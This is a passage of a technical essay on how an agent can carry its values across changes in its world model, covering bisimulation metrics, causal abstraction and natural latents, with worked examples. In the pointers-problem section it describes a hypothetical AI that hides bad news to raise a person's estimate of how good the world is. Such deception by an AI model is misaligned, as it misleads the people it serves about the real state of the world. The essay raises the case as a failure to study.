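*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each coarse state as a fixed mixture of fine states. It requires that, under every policy, one step from any of these mixtures leads to a combination of them. The value of a coarse state is then the weighted average of the values of its fine states, as in Jeffrey's rule, and the best policy carries over between the models. The paper describes its condition as strictly weaker than the standard one, but some groupings that satisfy bisimulation don't satisfy it. For example,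 suppose pressing the lump replaces its isotope with carbon-12 or carbon-13 at random. "Graphite" and "diamond" are still valid groups under bisimulation, but a policy that presses only carbon-12 changes the proportion of isotopes within the graphite group, so no fixed mixture works.

### Nearly equivalent states

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question of equivalence with a distance between states. In its common form, it is

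d(s, t) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(s, t, a) }.

Here W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one state's distribution over next states into the other's. Since d appears on both sides of the equation, a program sets every distance to zero and repeats the calculation until the distances settle. The distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and their optimal values never differ by more than that distance.

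Consider a carbon atom in a diamond that the agent leaves alone, with a reward of 1 for each 80-year step in which the atom is still carbon. A carbon-12 atom is stable, but a carbon-14 atom has about a 1% chance of turning into nitrogen in each step. The distance between carbon-12 and nitrogen is 1/(1 − γ), because their rewards differ by 1 forever. The distance between the two isotopes is therefore

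d = γ · (0.99 · d + 0.01/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.8, d is 0.19, about 4% of the carbon-12 atom's value of 5. With γ = 0.99, d is about 50, half the carbon-12 atom's value of 100. In both cases d equals the true difference in value. An agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how far ahead it plans. The horizon is 5 steps (400 years) in the first case and 100 steps (8,000 years) in the second.

An agent also needs to know how much it would lose by acting on a merged model. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, first published in 2016, bound this loss for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε. Their proof has three steps:

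1. Errors of up to ε accumulate over time, so the merged model's action values are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent may overrate one action and underrate another by that much, so a single choice can cost 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. It may make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

If the agent knows only that the rewards and group transitions of merged states differ by at most ε, the bound becomes 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where N is the number of fine states. For ε = 0.001 and N = 4, the bounds are:

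| Horizon (steps) | Highest possible value | Maximum loss, similar action values | Maximum loss, similar rewards and transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 7,940 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | about 1,000,000 |

A bound on the loss guarantees nothing if it is as large as the highest possible value. To limit the loss to a fixed share of that value, an agent that plans ten times further ahead needs the merged states' action values to match ten times more closely, or their rewards and transitions to match about a hundred times more closely. The bound based on rewards and transitions also grows with the number of fine states, so it becomes looser as the agent's physics model gains detail.

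These are worst cases, and actual losses are often much smaller. In Abel and colleagues' experiments, a simulated taxi driver lost nothing until ε reached about 0.025. Performance then fell sharply because the merged states no longer contained information the driver needed to complete the trip. In a randomly generated MDP with 100 states, the loss grew smoothly with ε. No two states in that MDP had identical action values, so an exact method couldn't have merged any.

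### Comparing two models

The original distance compares states within one MDP, but an agent that changes its physics model needs to compare states in the old model with states in the new one. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the distance to two MDPs with the same actions. It proves that the optimal values of two states in different models differ by at most the distance between the states, and derives strictly tighter bounds for merging states than the original distance gives.

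The distance also provably satisfies a triangle inequality across models, so the distance from model 1 to model 3 is never greater than the distance from 1 to 2 plus the distance from 2 to 3. Suppose the agent adds isotopes to its atomic model and later learns that carbon-14 decays. The first change moves the atom a distance of 0 and the second, with γ = 0.8, a distance of 0.19. The atom's value in the latest model is therefore within 0.19 of its value in the original one. An agent can use this to limit how far its values drift over a series of revisions, provided it has a reward function for each model.

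All the bounds so far contain 1/(1 − γ), so they don't apply to an agent that doesn't discount the future. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) instead defines the distance between two states through a game. A challenger picks one of the states and an action there. A matcher picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference between the two rewards, and the game continues from the new pair. The distance is the challenger's expected total score if both play as well as possible.

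If the matcher can bring both sides to the same state, it can copy every later move and the scoring stops. If the agent can't turn carbon-12 into nitrogen or nitrogen into carbon-12, the matcher can't do this, so the distance between them is infinite. Even when every state can be reached from every other, the challenger can sometimes score forever by switching sides. Zurek and colleagues therefore add a version in which the challenger must stay on one side. They prove that distances in this version are finite in such worlds if every action has some chance of leaving the state unchanged.

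They also bound the loss for an agent that wants the highest long-run average reward. The bound requires the best achievable average to be the same from every starting state. If the values and action values of merged states differ by at most ε, following the merged model's policy lowers the average by at most 16Kε, where K is the number of planning steps needed in the merged model to halve the difference between any two initial guesses about value. In a world where the effects of a choice soon fade, K is small, and ignoring a minor detail reduces the average reward per step only slightly, even if the agent plans for an endless future. Permanent changes such as radioactive decay can violate the condition on starting states, and the bound then doesn't apply.

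### What an agent can do and observe

Bisimulation assumes that the agent has the same options in both models, but what counts as an option can depend on the level of description. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a choice as a table. Each row is something the agent can do, each column is a possible state of its environment, and each cell is the resulting world. To coarsen the description, one applies a surjective map to every cell and deletes duplicate rows and columns. In the paper's example, a person may ask for chocolate and otherwise gets an apple or an orange. If the coarse description records only enjoyment, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the table's four columns reduce to two. The paper connects this coarsening to Savage's question of when the best act in a small world is also best in a larger one.

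An agent can ensure a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every column. It can observe a fact if it can act conditionally on it, meaning that for any two rows a and b, it has a row that gives the same worlds as a when the fact is true and the same worlds as b when it is false. Garrabrant's post *Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves that if a fact is definable in both the fine and the coarse description, the agent can ensure it in one exactly when it can in the other. If the agent can observe such a fact in the fine description, it can also observe it in the coarse one, but not always the reverse.

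The counterexample is a computer that receives a number and must say whether it is prime. It has six options:

| Option | If the number is prime | If it is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and answer truthfully | right, hot | right, hot |
| Compute and answer falsely | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
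| Waste energy and say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

If the description leaves out heat, the computer can observe whether the number is prime. For example, computing and answering truthfully gives the same worlds as saying "prime" when the number is prime and "not prime" when it isn't. Once the description includes heat, no option combines the two answers given without computing in this way. Such an option would have to give the right answer and keep the machine cool whether or not the number is prime, but computing makes the machine hot.

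This notion of observation is stricter than the everyday one. The computer can still find out whether the number is prime and ensure a correct answer in both descriptions, but in the finer description it can't use the information without leaving another trace. If it gave up the two options that keep it cool, it could observe primality in both descriptions, because every remaining option would make it equally hot.

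The heat from computing can also change the best choice. Suppose an agent must say whether a number is prime, half the numbers are prime, and a correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. In the coarse model, which leaves out the heat, computing the answer is worth 10 and guessing is worth 5. If the heat lowers the value of computing by 6, to 4, the agent should guess instead.

### The reward on the fine states

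For a refinement with a map f from fine states to coarse ones, bisimulation requires two equations to hold for every fine state s, action a and coarse state c:

R_fine(s, a) = R_coarse(f(s), a),

P(f(s′) = c | s, a) = P(c | f(s), a).

If both equations hold, added detail changes neither the rewards nor the transitions between groups, and every best action in the coarse model is still best in the fine one. The agent can test the transition equation by experiment.

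An agent can't use the equation for rewards to work out new values, because the equation already requires a reward function on the fine states. Suppose dampness has no effect on whether a room stays warm. An agent that values warm, dry rooms and warm, damp rooms at 10 each can merge them, but an agent with the same physics that values them at 12 and 4 can't. The pullback, which gives each fine state the reward of its coarse state, satisfies the equation by construction. An agent can still use bisimulation to check whether a proposed reward function preserves its old choices.

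The weaker conditions are circular in another way, because they require the optimal values in the fine model, which a coarse model is supposed to save the agent from computing. As Abel and colleagues point out, exact merging often requires solving the full problem first. Some methods avoid this. For example, *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) replaces a bound that depends on the unknown optimal values with one that a program can compute from mismatches in the equation for V. This is possible because the optimal values are determined by the transitions together with the rewards, which the physics model does not determine.

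## Causal models at two levels of detail

The total cholesterol in the blood is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which helps to prevent it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart. Medical researchers once thought that the total helped determine the risk of heart disease, but as *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) recounts, trials that changed it through diet gave conflicting results. Raising the total increased heart disease in some trials and reduced it in others.

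Suppose a patient's risk score is 2·LDL − HDL. A total of 200 could consist of 150 LDL and 50 HDL, for a risk of 250, or of 120 LDL and 80 HDL, for a risk of 160. The instruction "set the total to 200" therefore has no definite effect on risk. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call this an ambiguous manipulation. In their invented example, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the probability of heart disease is:

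| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| HDL high | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The total is "medium" if exactly one kind is high, so bringing a patient to a medium total gives a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind is high. Given their figures for how common each level is, people who already have a medium total have a risk of about 0.61, but neither way of reaching that total produces this risk. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would give one number without showing that the number depended on the diet.

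A coarse variable can also have a definite effect on one variable but an indefinite effect on another. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a risk of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on a second disease that depends on HDL alone is still indefinite.

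### Interventions and the commuting square

A structural causal model has a list of variables, an equation for each variable that computes it from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening differs from observing that X equals x. A high thermometer reading is evidence that the room is warm, but taping the needle at 30 degrees doesn't warm the room.

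To compare a fine model with a coarse one, we need two maps. The map τ sends each fine state to a coarse state, like the map f of a refinement. The map ω sends each fine intervention to a coarse one. There are then two ways to forecast the coarse result of a fine intervention i. One can intervene in the fine model and summarise the result with τ, or translate the intervention with ω and carry it out in the coarse model. The models are consistent if both routes give the same probabilities:

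τ(P_fine(· | do(i))) = P_coarse(· | do(ω(i))), for every allowed intervention i.

Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say the square commutes. Bisimulation has a similar requirement for a fixed list of actions, but here the interventions can set any variable or combination of variables.

Suppose two heaters warm four rooms. Each kilowatt from the first heater warms the rooms by 2, 1, 1 and 0 degrees, and each kilowatt from the second warms them by 0, 1, 1 and 2 degrees. The coarse model contains only the average power and the average rise in temperature.

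| Power of the two heaters | Rise in rooms 1 to 4 | Average power | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kW and 1 kW | 6, 4, 4, 2 | 2 kW | 4 degrees |
| 1 kW and 3 kW | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 2 kW | 4 degrees |

Both heaters add 4 degrees per kilowatt in total across the four rooms, so the average rise is always twice the average power, however the power is divided between them. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this more generally. If n causes act linearly on m effects, and each cause has the same total effect a, the averages form a consistent coarse model in which the average effect is an/m times the average cause. (Their paper prints the coefficient as a/m, which would give 1 here instead of 2.) The cholesterol example doesn't meet this condition because its causes have different total effects: a unit of LDL adds 2 to the risk and a unit of HDL subtracts 1.

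Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine one if the square commutes and ω meets two further conditions. First, ω must reach every allowed coarse intervention, so that each has at least one physical counterpart. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention adds to another, the coarse version of the first must add to the coarse version of the second. Without the second condition, the coarse model could describe an untouched system as one that somebody had intervened on. ω could also translate "set X₂ to 0" as "set Y to 1", and "set both X₁ and X₂ to 0" as "set Y to 0". The second intervention adds to the first in the fine model but contradicts it in the coarse one.

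### Stronger definitions

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) show that exact transformations can connect unrelated models. If two models allow no interventions and each gives all its probability to a single background condition, each has only one possible outcome. A map that sends every state of one model to the other's outcome is then an exact transformation. They rule this out by requiring a *uniform transformation*, which must work for every probability distribution over the fine model's background conditions.

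A uniform transformation still lets the modeller choose ω too freely. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two are independent in another. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet changing X₁ alone affects X₂ only in the first model. In Beckers and Halpern's next definition, *τ-abstraction*, the state map τ determines the intervention map ω. A fine intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if τ maps the fine states compatible with the fine intervention exactly onto the coarse states compatible with the coarse one. The map τ must also reach every coarse state, which prevents the coarse model from containing an extra switch whose "off" position corresponds to nothing in the fine model.

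*Strong abstraction* requires consistency for every intervention on the coarse variables and every fine intervention that τ can translate. Beckers and Halpern use a falling object to show how demanding this is. The fine model contains the object's speed, height and mass, and the coarse model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so τ translates this intervention as "do nothing". But if the object is moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, changing its mass from 1 to 2 kilograms doubles both energies, so the coarse model is not a strong abstraction. It is still a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions set speed, height and mass together.

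The strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each coarse variable to summarise its own separate group of fine variables. The two energies don't meet this condition, because mass contributes to both. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) addresses the conjecture using category theory.

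### Measuring the error

Most useful coarse models are only approximately consistent with the detailed model. The ideal gas law, for instance, is slightly wrong about every real gas. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure this error by computing the result of an intervention in two ways. One applies the intervention in the detailed model and translates the result into the coarse model's variables. The other translates first and then intervenes in the coarse model. The error is the largest distance between the two results over all allowed interventions. In a deterministic model they also take the largest distance over background conditions, and in a probabilistic one they average over those conditions. If the error is zero, the abstraction is exact.

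The result depends heavily on the list of interventions. Rischel and Weichwald point out that total cholesterol is a better summary if doctors prescribe only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL. With the risk score 2·LDL − HDL and a total of 200, the best single prediction has these errors:

| LDL levels the diets can produce | Range of risk | Best prediction | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
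| 120 to 125 | 160 to 175 | 167.5 | 7.5 |
| 120 to 150 | 160 to 250 | 205 | 45 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 to 400 | 250 | 150 |

The worst case can be too pessimistic if some ways of carrying out an intervention are very unlikely. Setting a room to 70°F (21°C) could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that. Beckers and colleagues allow an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each fine intervention given the coarse one. If doctors aiming for a total of 200 use the 120/80 diet nine times in ten and the 150/50 diet otherwise, a prediction of 160 has an expected error of 9. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) instead computes a separate error for each pair of a coarse intervention and a fine one that implements it, which can help identify the implementation responsible for the error.

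Even if a coarse model exactly abstracts a fine model, a slight error in the fine model may become many times larger in the coarse one. For example, a coarse model that records only whether a tank is above or below boiling point can be completely wrong because the fine model is off by a tenth of a degree.

All these numbers depend on how the distance between states is measured. Beckers and colleagues let the user choose the measure, since one researcher may care about errors in predicted height and another may not. Rischel and Weichwald object that this requires the user to decide how important the new coarse variables are before knowing whether they are any good. They also argue that if the user already knows the model's task, it would be simpler to judge the model by the actions it leads to.

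### When coarse values rank interventions correctly

A consistent coarse model predicts its own variables correctly, but an agent also needs it to rank interventions correctly. Two conditions together are sufficient:

1. The square commutes for every allowed intervention.
2. The fine utility function is the pullback of the coarse one, so U_fine(s) = U_coarse(τ(s)) for every fine state s.

As with any pullback, condition 2 means that the expected utility of an allowed intervention i depends only on the probabilities of the coarse states c. Condition 1 makes those probabilities the same in both models, so

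EU_fine(i) = Σ_c U_coarse(c) · P_fine(τ(s) = c | do(i)) = Σ_c U_coarse(c) · P_coarse(c | do(ω(i))) = EU_coarse(ω(i)).

Every intervention has the same expected utility in both models, so the ranking of interventions is the same. The ranking also stays the same if the fine model's utilities are a positive multiple of the coarse model's utilities plus a constant.

Condition 2 is stricter than necessary if the agent has few options. The fine states within each coarse state only need to have an *average* utility equal to the coarse utility under every allowed intervention. Suppose the occupant of room 1 cares only about making that room as warm as possible, and a single dial always gives both heaters the same power. All four rooms then warm up equally, so ranking the dial's settings by average temperature gives the same order as the occupant's preferences.

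At the other extreme, if the agent can put the world into any fine state, condition 2 is necessary. If states s and t map to the same coarse state, setting s and setting t are indistinguishable in the coarse model and rank equally there. So s and t must have the same fine utility.

Causal feature learning, an earlier method, groups fine-grained states by their causal relations alone. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that it sometimes merges states that an agent has practical reasons to keep apart, and separates states that the agent has good reason to merge. Their alternative takes the agent's utilities into account. This makes the grouping more useful for that agent but less useful for another with different goals, or for the same agent after its goals change.

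### Bandits at two levels

In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024), Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues study what happens when an agent carries decisions between models. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. In a causal bandit, the actions are interventions in a causal model and the reward is one of the model's variables. Zennaro and colleagues link two such bandits by an abstraction and examine whether the best action in the more detailed one maps to the best action in the coarser one.

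Even an exact abstraction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time, and the abstraction swaps the names of the two treatments and also swaps "success" and "failure". The coarse model then has the same probabilities as the fine one and the square commutes, but the best treatment maps to the worst. The same kind of symmetry made de Blanc's method fail in the two-room world.

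Zennaro and colleagues note that one can rule this out by requiring the abstraction to keep outcomes in order from worst to best. But their second counterexample passes that test, because the gaps between rewards can still change. Suppose one action always gives a medium reward, while another gives the low reward or the high one with equal probability:

| | Low, medium and high reward | Sure action | Risky action | Best action |
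|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine model | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | sure |
| Coarse model | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | risky |

Both examples satisfy the first condition for ranking interventions and violate the second.

Zennaro and colleagues therefore measure two errors. The consistency error e is the largest distance between the reward distributions produced by the two routes round the square. The reward discrepancy s is the largest change that the abstraction itself makes to any action's reward distribution. An action's average reward differs between the fine and coarse models by at most e + s. The best action therefore stays best, or ties for best, if e + s is at most half the gap between its average reward and the next best action's, because lowering one average and raising the other by half the gap only makes them equal. In the table, the gap is 0.1, so e + s must be at most 0.05. The abstraction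 is exact, so e is 0, but s is 0.4, which is above the limit.

If the abstraction doesn't preserve the best action, an agent that copies the translated best action will repeat the same mistake forever. The paper also tests a more careful method, in which the agent translates the estimated average rewards, discards only actions that are clearly worse, and keeps learning in the coarse model. In simulations, this method beat learning from scratch when the possible rewards were 0, 1 and 2, but did worse when they were 0.4, 0.5 and 10. In a test based on data from online advertising, the paper's methods did better than learning directly in the coarse model.

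An agent whose physics model gains detail needs to go the other way, from coarse to fine. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, prove that the best fine action maps to a coarse action whose average reward is within 2(s + e) of the coarse best. The argument takes three steps:

1. The best fine action loses at most s + e when the agent translates it into the coarse model.
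2. Before translation, it is at least as good as any fine action that maps to the coarse best.
3. That other action gains at most s + e in translation.

So if the best coarse action averages 0.8 and s + e is 0.05, the agent can safely discard every coarse action that averages less than 0.7, along with the fine actions that map to it. It then searches only the remaining fine actions, and the best of these may not map to the coarse action it originally chose.

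Dyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated epidemic, in which the agent tried to minimise infections by locking down one community. The coarse model had fewer, larger communities and longer time steps. Twenty trials in the coarse model followed by a hundred in the fine one gave better results than a hundred trials in the fine model alone, as long as the agent discarded actions aggressively enough. This case was favourable because the best fine community lay inside the best coarse one. The guarantee also requires the agent to know s and e, which it may be unable to measure without exploring the fine model first.

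Abstractions can also connect models that contain agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves, for one worked example, that a single agent in the coarse model behaves rationally with a utility equal to the reward.

### Learning abstractions, including lossy ones

In most applications, an expert proposes a coarse model and then checks whether the fine system implements it. For neural networks, for example, researchers check this using interchange interventions, which copy internal values from one run of the network into another. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, instead learn the coarse model directly from fine measurements. They assume that the graph of causes and effects among the fine variables is low-rank, which roughly means that a few hidden quantities carry the influence between them. They prove that these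 hidden quantities form a causal abstraction and give conditions under which they can be identified from the data. An agent could use a method like this to find candidate coarse variables in an unlabelled physics model, but the method does not assign utilities to them.

Any method that compresses data may merge states that have different effects, as adding LDL and HDL cholesterol together does. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) define the abstract invariance condition, which requires merged values to have the same effects. Most definitions of abstraction depend on this condition, but it is hard to verify when the true fine model is unknown. Their *projected abstractions* do not require this condition, because they treat a coarse intervention as a random choice among the fine interventions it could stand for and move the lost information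 into the coarse model's background factors.

Their running example is about insurance. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but 0.1 under plan 2. Two companies of equal size sell the plans. Plan 1 makes up 80% of the first company's cheap plans and 20% of the second's. The coarse model merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap". If we weight the two plans by how often each company sells them, a claim under a cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.74 at the first company, 0.26 at the second and 0.5 overall.

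These forecasts are sound for a customer who asks for a cheap plan and takes what the company offers, but they are a poor guide for one who can choose the exact plan. Suppose a successful claim is worth 1 and a cheap plan saves 0.3. In the coarse model, a cheap plan is worth 0.8 on average and the expensive one 0.9, so the customer should buy the expensive one. In the fine model, plan 1, which is cheap, is worth 1.2, more than the expensive plan. Merging the cheap plans is harmless only if the customer can't tell them apart or can't act on the difference.

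Another way to limit the damage is to require the coarse model to agree with the fine one on fewer predictions. Under the looser definition in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a coarse model can be an abstraction of a fine one for particular predictions only, even for a single causal effect. An agent could then keep the part of its old model that it still needs and discard the rest. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) considers a stricter requirement, consistency in all of the infinitely many possible environments, but concludes that learning such an abstraction is computationally infeasible and would require data from environments that may be physically unattainable.

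### New interventions

The main weakness of causal abstraction is that consistency is always relative to a chosen set of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that each of their examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions in the fine model. Methods for learning abstractions have the same limitation. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), for example, defines an abstraction's error as the worst case over the chosen interventions, so adding an intervention can raise the error but never reduce it.

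Agents acquire new abilities, which is a serious problem if their coarse causal model cannot represent the effects. Beckers and Halpern describe an election in which 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can influence them only by showing one or both of two advertisements. Everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities, so a coarse model needs only the number of votes from each group and the winner. Suppose the campaign then learns how to change one particular person's vote, which could decide a close election. The coarse model cannot represent this, because the effect on the group's total depends on how that person would have voted otherwise, and the model leaves that out.

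Stronger definitions don't remove the difficulty. Beckers and Halpern note that the election example can be extended to satisfy even constructive abstraction, which covers every intervention that τ can translate. But τ can't translate a change to a single vote, so the definition places no requirement on it. Soft interventions cause further trouble. They replace a variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant, as when someone installs a thermostat instead of fixing a heater's power. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) proves that simply extending Beckers and Halpern's definition to soft interventions isn't sufficient, and proposes requiring consistency for every setting of all the variables, including the background ones.

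The coarse model can fail to reflect the agent's values even when its predictions remain exact. Suppose the occupant of room 1 replaces the single dial with a separate dial for each heater. The average temperature still rises by twice the average power. But the coarse model doesn't distinguish settings of 3 and 1 kilowatts from settings of 1 and 3 kilowatts, and the first pair warms room 1 by 6 degrees while the second warms it by 2. Checking the square would not reveal this problem, so the occupant would also have to check that the coarse utility still matches the average fine utility under the new settings.

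An agent could repeat both checks whenever it gains an ability, but it would need the fine model and would have to notice that the ability was new. Intervention distributions are especially likely to fail when an agent gains an ability, because they describe how people have carried out an instruction in the past. A heater with a fan spreads warmth evenly, so an average of 20 degrees is a good summary of a comfortable room. A more capable agent that looks for the cheapest way to reach the same average might leave nine-tenths of the room at 10 degrees and heat the last tenth to 110.

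## Concepts that any adequate model must contain

Causal abstraction compares two existing models, so an agent can't use it before finding its next physics model. Until then, it would help to know which of the agent's concepts any good successor model will also contain. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, came to this question by asking what human values are about.

### Values and latent variables

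A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Trees and other people's moods are latent variables, since our eyes register only light and we infer the rest. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values mostly concern latent variables. People want others, including those they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, even if they never find out.

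This makes it hard to teach values to a machine. Suppose an AI learns a person's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds. Pictures of a world with a hidden genocide may look much like pictures of a world without one, so the person ranks the two about equally. Mass graves usually appear in the pictures because journalists photographed them, so the AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. It is optimising the person's estimate of how good the world is, and hiding bad news raises that estimate. Watching what the person does won't solve this, because choices provide no evidence about the value of things they don't affect.

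The AI can't simply adopt the person's world model, because that model may predict badly. But a better model may not define the latent variables the person cares about. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, a good world model contains nothing to translate that value into. The AI should then return an error message and let the person decide what to do. Trees are more likely to have a counterpart in a better model. Examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to represent the pattern.

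Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a given latent. This is the same problem as finding the map φ, where the old model is in a human head and the new one is in a machine. Matching the two models' predictions isn't enough to solve it because, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out, a neural network can generate text much like what people write and still have very different internals.

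### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on how to divide some of what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of values, but their latent variables may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

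The answer involves two conditions:

- *Mediation.* A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. Once you know the bias of a coin, for example, one batch of flips tells you nothing more about the next.
- *Redundancy.* A latent R is redundant if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone also determines it, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph if you can read it from any small patch of the frame.

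A natural latent meets both conditions. Bob's latent only has to mediate, that is, explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common.

The central theorem states that a mediator M always determines a redundant variable R. In the exact case, the proof takes three steps:

1. Fix a value of M. X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
2. f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are then independent too, because each depends on only one of the parts.
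3. Both are equal to R, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can do this only if neither of them varies.

R therefore has a single value for each value of M. Informally, M is the only channel through which the two parts share information, so anything that both parts record must pass through it. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. If both are natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only by a re-embedding.

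The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and she wants a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob might use. Bob can use X₁ itself, because X₁ is fixed once you know it and so is trivially independent of X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, which means it must be redundant.

A medical example shows what can go wrong without redundancy. Half of a clinic's patients are ill, and two doctors each make the right diagnosis 90% of the time, independently given the patient's condition. Alice's model has illness as its latent variable. Bob's model has no concept of illness. Its latent is the first doctor's verdict, which is positive half the time, and the second doctor agrees with that verdict 82% of the time. The two models give every pair of verdicts the same probability, but inferring illness from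 Bob's latent gives the wrong answer for 10% of patients.

If X₁ and X₂ are the votes of two separate panels of nine such doctors, each panel's majority is wrong only about once in 1,100 cases. With this much evidence, illness is very nearly redundant, and any latent that explains why the panels agree must come close to determining it.

Wentworth and Lorell also give two reasons to expect many systems to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input. These arguments concern what optimisation favours, and whether trained networks converge on natural latents is an empirical question.

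### Coins and gases

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. In the approximate case, the theorem becomes

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

Here H(R | M) is the entropy of R given M, ε_med measures how far M is from mediating perfectly, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the entropies of R given X₁ and given X₂.

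In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias, M, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, R, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then records the median of another 1,000 flips. M mediates exactly between the two batches because they are independent given the bias. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second nearly always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. A short program calculates the remaining uncertainty about R as 0.058 bits.

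A rough estimate gives a similar result. After a thousand flips, the bias is known to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of ½. The probability of that is about 0.06, and in those cases about one bit is missing.

Wentworth and Lorell use an error of 0.058 bits for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. One of the two errors is zero, so 0.058 bits is also a valid bound. They leave this tighter bound as an exercise.

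Temperature is an approximate natural latent. Any region of a gas in equilibrium gives almost the same temperature, as long as the region is large enough to have one. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, enough in principle to fix the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. Because the molecules move chaotically, their detailed states in well-separated regions are approximately independent given the temperature. A physicist who had never heard of molecules could have expected any later theory of gases to contain temperature in some form, provided that the theory explained why measurements in distant regions agree.

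### From a concept to a utility function

If an old concept R is redundant and the new model's latents M mediate between the same observations, the theorem guarantees a function φ with R = φ(M), which is the map needed for the pullback. R doesn't have to mediate, but if it doesn't, the result might be trivial, since a constant is also redundant.

For the diamond maximizer, let X₁ be the light that a heated sample gives off and X₂ its chemical reactions. Suppose each is enough to identify the element. A nuclear model has to explain why certain light goes with certain reactions, and whatever latent it uses for this must determine the element, even if the programmers have never heard of protons. In our physics, the latent includes the charge of the nucleus, and φ maps every nucleus with six protons to "carbon". The agent can calculate φ for a state of the new model by working out what light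 that state would produce and applying the old test to that light.

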